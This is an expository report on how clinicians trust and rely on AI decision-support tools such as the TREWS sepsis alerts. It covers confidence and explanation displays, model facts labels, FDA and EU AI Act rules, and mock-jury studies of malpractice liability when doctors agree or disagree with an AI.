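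Clinicians' trust in TREWS came mostly from watching how it behaved with different patients, listening to colleagues who recommended it and looking for studies of its accuracy. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled the doctor's own. *Physicians’ Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* describes similar attitudes among emergency physicians, who were willing to use a model's risk estimates despite understanding little about how it worked. Some cited their trust in the department's leaders, and knowing the researchers personally made them more comfortable. A colleague's recommendation is useful if the colleague has checked the system's performance, but it can also spread misplaced trust.

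Clinicians could also check TREWS alerts at the bedside, an advantage that few explanations could match. At their request, the developers had made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, which made the alerts easier to believe but delayed them. An alert that came before any visible symptoms could be more valuable, but doctors would have less to check it against. When asked what would persuade them to act on such an early alert, doctors suggested clinical trials or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who then developed sepsis.

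In two years of records from five hospitals, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour. Henry and colleagues report that users of most other systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital employs dedicated staff. Clinicians could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they knew more. They confirmed sepsis in about 10,700 (38%) of the alerts they evaluated and did not confirm it in about 17,400.

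These numbers show that clinicians did not accept every alert, but not how often they were right. Clinicians who dismissed an alert may have correctly rejected a false alarm or missed a case of sepsis, and those who confirmed one may have used sound judgement or relied too much on the alert. Some of those interviewed feared such over-reliance, and one had already seen people follow a tool's output and stop assessing patients for themselves.

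The figures also don't show whether anyone looked at the stars before deciding. Every user had access to them, so no comparison group saw the same alerts without an explanation. Comparing TREWS with Sepsis Watch would not show whether the stars helped, because the two hospitals differed in their models, staff and the way alerts reached doctors. To find out, a hospital would have to show the stars with some alerts and hide them with others, record each clinician's judgement, and later check which patients had sepsis.

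## Other safeguards against misreading, and what the law requires

Clinicians came to trust TREWS mostly by watching how it behaved with different patients. A display could instead show them how reliable a prediction is, without explaining how the model made it. Hospitals could also train staff differently, change when clinicians see a prediction or change which data the model uses. Researchers have tested these safeguards much less often than explanations. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 19 examined explanations, two examined displays of the AI's certainty and one examined whether clinicians should see the advice before or after making their own judgement.

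### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing physicians how accurate a model has been on past cases resembling the current one. The recommendation is based on an experiment first reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 272 US adults, recruited online, who guessed strangers' incomes, and none took part as physicians.

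Participants read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on ten people, then judged 40 more, and learned after each answer whether it was right. The AI, a random forest, judged 32 of the 40 correctly. Its confidence was the average probability that its decision trees gave to the predicted answer.

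The researchers estimated the AI's accuracy on similar cases by training a separate decision tree to predict the random forest's errors. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the percentage of the person's group that the forest had classified correctly, such as 82.5%. A sepsis alert could similarly show its accuracy for the patient's age group, since alerts in the Boston evaluation were right more often for younger patients than for older ones.

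| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, by one or two answers out of 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Showing confidence also worked at least as well as showing accuracy on similar people, so the results give little reason to prefer the latter.

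Wang and colleagues also say that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results suggest otherwise. For half of the AI's errors, the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which both figures were misleadingly high. The odds that participants followed these wrong predictions were 1.9 times as high when they saw accuracy on similar cases as when they saw the prediction alone, and 2.8 times as high when they saw confidence. When the figures were suitably low, the odds fell by 45% and 39%, respectively.

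### Confidence displays and abstention

A confidence figure has to be calibrated like any other probability. The two studies of certainty in the review by Jackson and colleagues had mixed results. In one, showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses, but they did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they deferred to the AI. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

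*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared confidence with written explanations in an experiment that used puzzles instead of patients. Without AI, participants solved 24.6% of the puzzles. With AI they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the display, and the differences between displays were not significant. The pattern of errors did seem to differ:

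| Display | Agreed with a correct prediction | Recovered from a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |

This looks like the pattern in the skin experiment, where written rationales made both right and wrong advice more persuasive. Participants rated their understanding about the same with both displays, so a survey would not have revealed the difference.

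A model can also abstain, which means giving no prediction when the uncertainty is too high. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a hospital hides its 25 least certain predictions, of which 12 are wrong. The model is then right about 67 of the remaining 75, or 89%. But clinicians lose 13 correct predictions, and the eight remaining errors are among the model's more certain predictions. The screen also has to distinguish "no prediction" from "no alert", or clinicians could think the model had rated the patient as low risk.

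### Deciding before seeing the prediction

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. They asked 199 online participants to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

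Tests in medicine have been less encouraging. Jackson and colleagues reviewed only one study of the order of advice and assessment, which found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's assessment before making their own. In the skin experiment, the order made little difference to final accuracy.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) studied different ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty. Participants judged 15 possible skin cancers before seeing the AI's prediction. They were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the AI, which was itself right on 12 of the 15 (80%). Group accuracy rose on the cases the AI got right and fell on those it got wrong, so deciding first did not prevent over-reliance.

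Under-reliance can be the larger problem for specialists. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, compared dermatologists' decisions before and after they saw an AI's advice:

| First decision and AI's advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Switched in 139 (10%) |
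| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept their decision in 487 (86%) |

These dermatologists abandoned 82 correct decisions but missed 1,245 chances to correct a wrong one. Encouraging them to keep their first judgement would have addressed the less common error.

Deciding first also takes time, and it doesn't suit alerts, which appear before the clinician has asked anything. But a hospital that records the first judgement can later check whether its staff rely on the model appropriately.

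### Training

Jackson and colleagues found little evidence that general teaching about AI helps clinicians. Educational interventions did not change their trust. Greater knowledge of AI had no effect on performance in one study and was associated with worse performance in another.

Asking physicians to think about their trust may not be enough either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read a patient's history and an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Those who completed a step meant to calibrate their trust were no more accurate than those who did not. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and they got no feedback during the exercise showing that they were too trusting.

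Training in how to use a particular result seems more promising. If the Danish physicians used negative dipsticks well because of their training, teaching them a similar rule for the AI tool might have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

Practice with feedback is worth testing as a way for clinicians to learn how far to trust an AI, because clinicians received no feedback on their performance in any of the 45 reviewed studies. Wang and colleagues suggest that people learn this through exposure rather than explanation, since participants in the income experiment made better decisions without reporting better understanding. However, the experiment could not measure the effect of exposure, because every group that saw the AI had the same practice and feedback.

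### Leaving out what the clinician already knows

Clinicians may count evidence twice when a model uses findings they have already considered. Telling the Danish physicians about such an overlap made almost no difference. Developers could instead leave those findings out of the model. A radiologist reading an X-ray would get more independent evidence from a model that uses only blood tests than from one that processes the same image.

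A sepsis model that doesn't use clinicians' orders can't base its predictions on a colleague's suspicion, but it also has less information. The basic model of this kind that Kamran and colleagues tested did little better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis. Hiding findings from the clinician instead would be riskier, because a clinician who can't see an input can't notice that it is wrong. Most of the Danish physicians also wanted to see the dipstick result for themselves.

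Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. They conclude that unless radiologists' errors in combining evidence can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. That would prevent double counting, but nobody would check the cases given to the AI.

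### Model facts labels

In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke proposed a one-page "model facts" label for clinicians, similar to the label on a medicine, and wrote one for Sepsis Watch. The label covers what the model predicts, which patients and hospitals its data came from, how accurate it is, how to use it, and when not to use it.

A label could address several of the misreadings described earlier. The cost model's label could have read "predicts spending, not illness", and the pneumonia model's could have read "assumes usual hospital care; do not use to send patients home". But somebody would have had to recognise each problem before writing the warning. A label might also correct the assumption that a model has been tested. Vinas and colleagues did not tell physicians whether their invented AI had been validated, and suspect that most assumed it had.

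The 2020 article presented a design and did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with it. Studies of similar information have had mixed results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested the effect of telling people how an AI behaved on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions did not improve overall accuracy in a task with satellite images. They did in another task, but mainly because people relied more on the AI in cases that the descriptions did not cover. Describing some of the AI's weaknesses may therefore have made it seem more trustworthy in other cases.

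Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians trusted a system more when they were shown its performance figures. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. Average trust was 4.65 when the display showed the AI's performance and 4.62 when it showed how much each input contributed, compared with 4.95 for a familiar points score. The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether either display would have helped clinicians notice an error.

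### Explanation cards

In October 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards, which describe what a reader can conclude from one particular explanation, whereas a model facts label describes the model itself. The cards are mainly meant to move responsibility from the user, who can't tell how a complex model behaves, to the provider, who can run the model and check.

One example is a card for a counterfactual about a rejected loan. The applicant learns from it that saving 100 Deutschmarks would lead to approval, and that saving more would too, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. She also learns that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. A card for a sepsis alert could give the ranges of heart rate and blood pressure within which the counterfactual stays true.

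The card for SHAP values is more technical. For a heart disease prediction, software finds the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and plots their SHAP values for age, with a line through them. It then varies each neighbour's age, reruns the model, and draws dotted lines around the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. If the dotted lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge roughly how age affects predictions for similar patients. The card includes a warning against doing this when the lines are far apart.

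This would address the misreading in the earlier angina example, but it would not show whether age causes heart disease or whether the prediction is right. The card also gives doctors another chart to interpret, when the medical students Rago and colleagues tested already struggled with SHAP values. Each explanation method and use would need its own card. Günther and colleagues have not tested their cards on clinicians and leave user studies to future work.

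### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to the professional.
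- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency advises developers to explain the software's purpose, logic and data in plain language and to report how they validated it. It also relaxed its approach to software that makes a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

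The fourth condition rests on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it for themselves. Experiments give only limited support for this. Dermatology physicians often gave up a correct answer when a cited source seemed to support a wrong one, and TREWS users had little time to look at the reasons for an alert. The condition requires only that the software make review possible, so a product could meet it even if few clinicians ever reviewed the basis of a recommendation.

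The exemption does not cover software that reads X-rays or scans, so adding a heat map can't exempt such a product from the FDA's authority. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Device makers want the agency to keep its current approach.

A separate federal rule on health information technology covers predictive tools that come with certified electronic health record systems. From January 2025, it required the systems' developers to give users access to 31 kinds of information about each tool, including its intended use, uses to avoid, training data and results of outside validation. In December 2025, the office responsible for the rule proposed removing this requirement as part of a deregulation package.

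This rule relies more on information about the model than on reasons for individual predictions. The income experiment suggests that an overall accuracy figure does little to help someone make a single decision. But the information could be useful without doctors reading 31 items during a shift, because a hospital committee could use it to reject a model tested on unsuitable patients, or to find out that a score means something different at another site.

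### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, such as hospitals, that use them. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough to let deployers "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must describe the system's limits and any features that help explain its output. The article doesn't require SHAP, heat maps or any other particular explanation method.

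Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and override the system. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* objects that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how AI affects people's decisions. Article 14 does mention automation bias, but being aware of a bias may not prevent it. In several experiments, wrong advice misled clinicians who were free to reject it.

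These duties do not yet apply. Under a 2026 amendment, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Technical standards for meeting them are still in preparation. Researchers can test whether clinicians interpret an output correctly, which is the goal Article 13 sets. But if the standards require only that an explanation be present, a display could comply even if most clinicians misread it.

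Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) presents this as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven recommendations in general. Günther and colleagues point out that the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a medical device that is high-risk for another reason may fall outside it. EU data protection law also gives people a right to information about decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar notes that having a clinician make the final decision can weaken a patient's claim under that law.

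Neither law states what makes a clinical explanation meaningful. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform poorly and what the alternatives are, then checking whether they can use the information. Most of this information is about reliability and choices rather than how the model works. The approach also depends on clinicians understanding the prediction, and the experiments show they often don't.

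### Malpractice risk for doctors who disagree with AI

The right to override a system is less useful if doctors fear being sued for doing so. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported on research with mock juries. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

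More than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed lung cancer. For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

For the lung cancer, the figure was 79% when the AI had found it. A radiologist therefore looked worse for disagreeing with an AI that was right, but no worse for agreeing with one that was wrong. This could encourage radiologists to accept false alarms and order unnecessary tests.

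Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced the effect. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but this fell to a third among those told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "clear" results that are wrong. Error rates on a model's label could therefore matter in court even if clinicians seldom read them.

In a follow-up study with the brain bleed case, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the AI-flagged scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Penn State notes that the study did not explore why. A second reading may be legally safer, but it takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

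Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added participants from Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. In each version, a chemotherapy dose harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

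| Dose given | US public (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group gave a higher average rating when the doctor had followed the AI, although not all the differences were significant. To German physicians, the AI's support made a non-standard dose seem as reasonable as a standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the same results suggest that a doctor who correctly overrules an AI could be harder to defend if the patient is later harmed.

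These were short written cases, whereas real juries hear from experts and discuss the evidence. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents. In one Alabama case involving software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient, and to require developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance.
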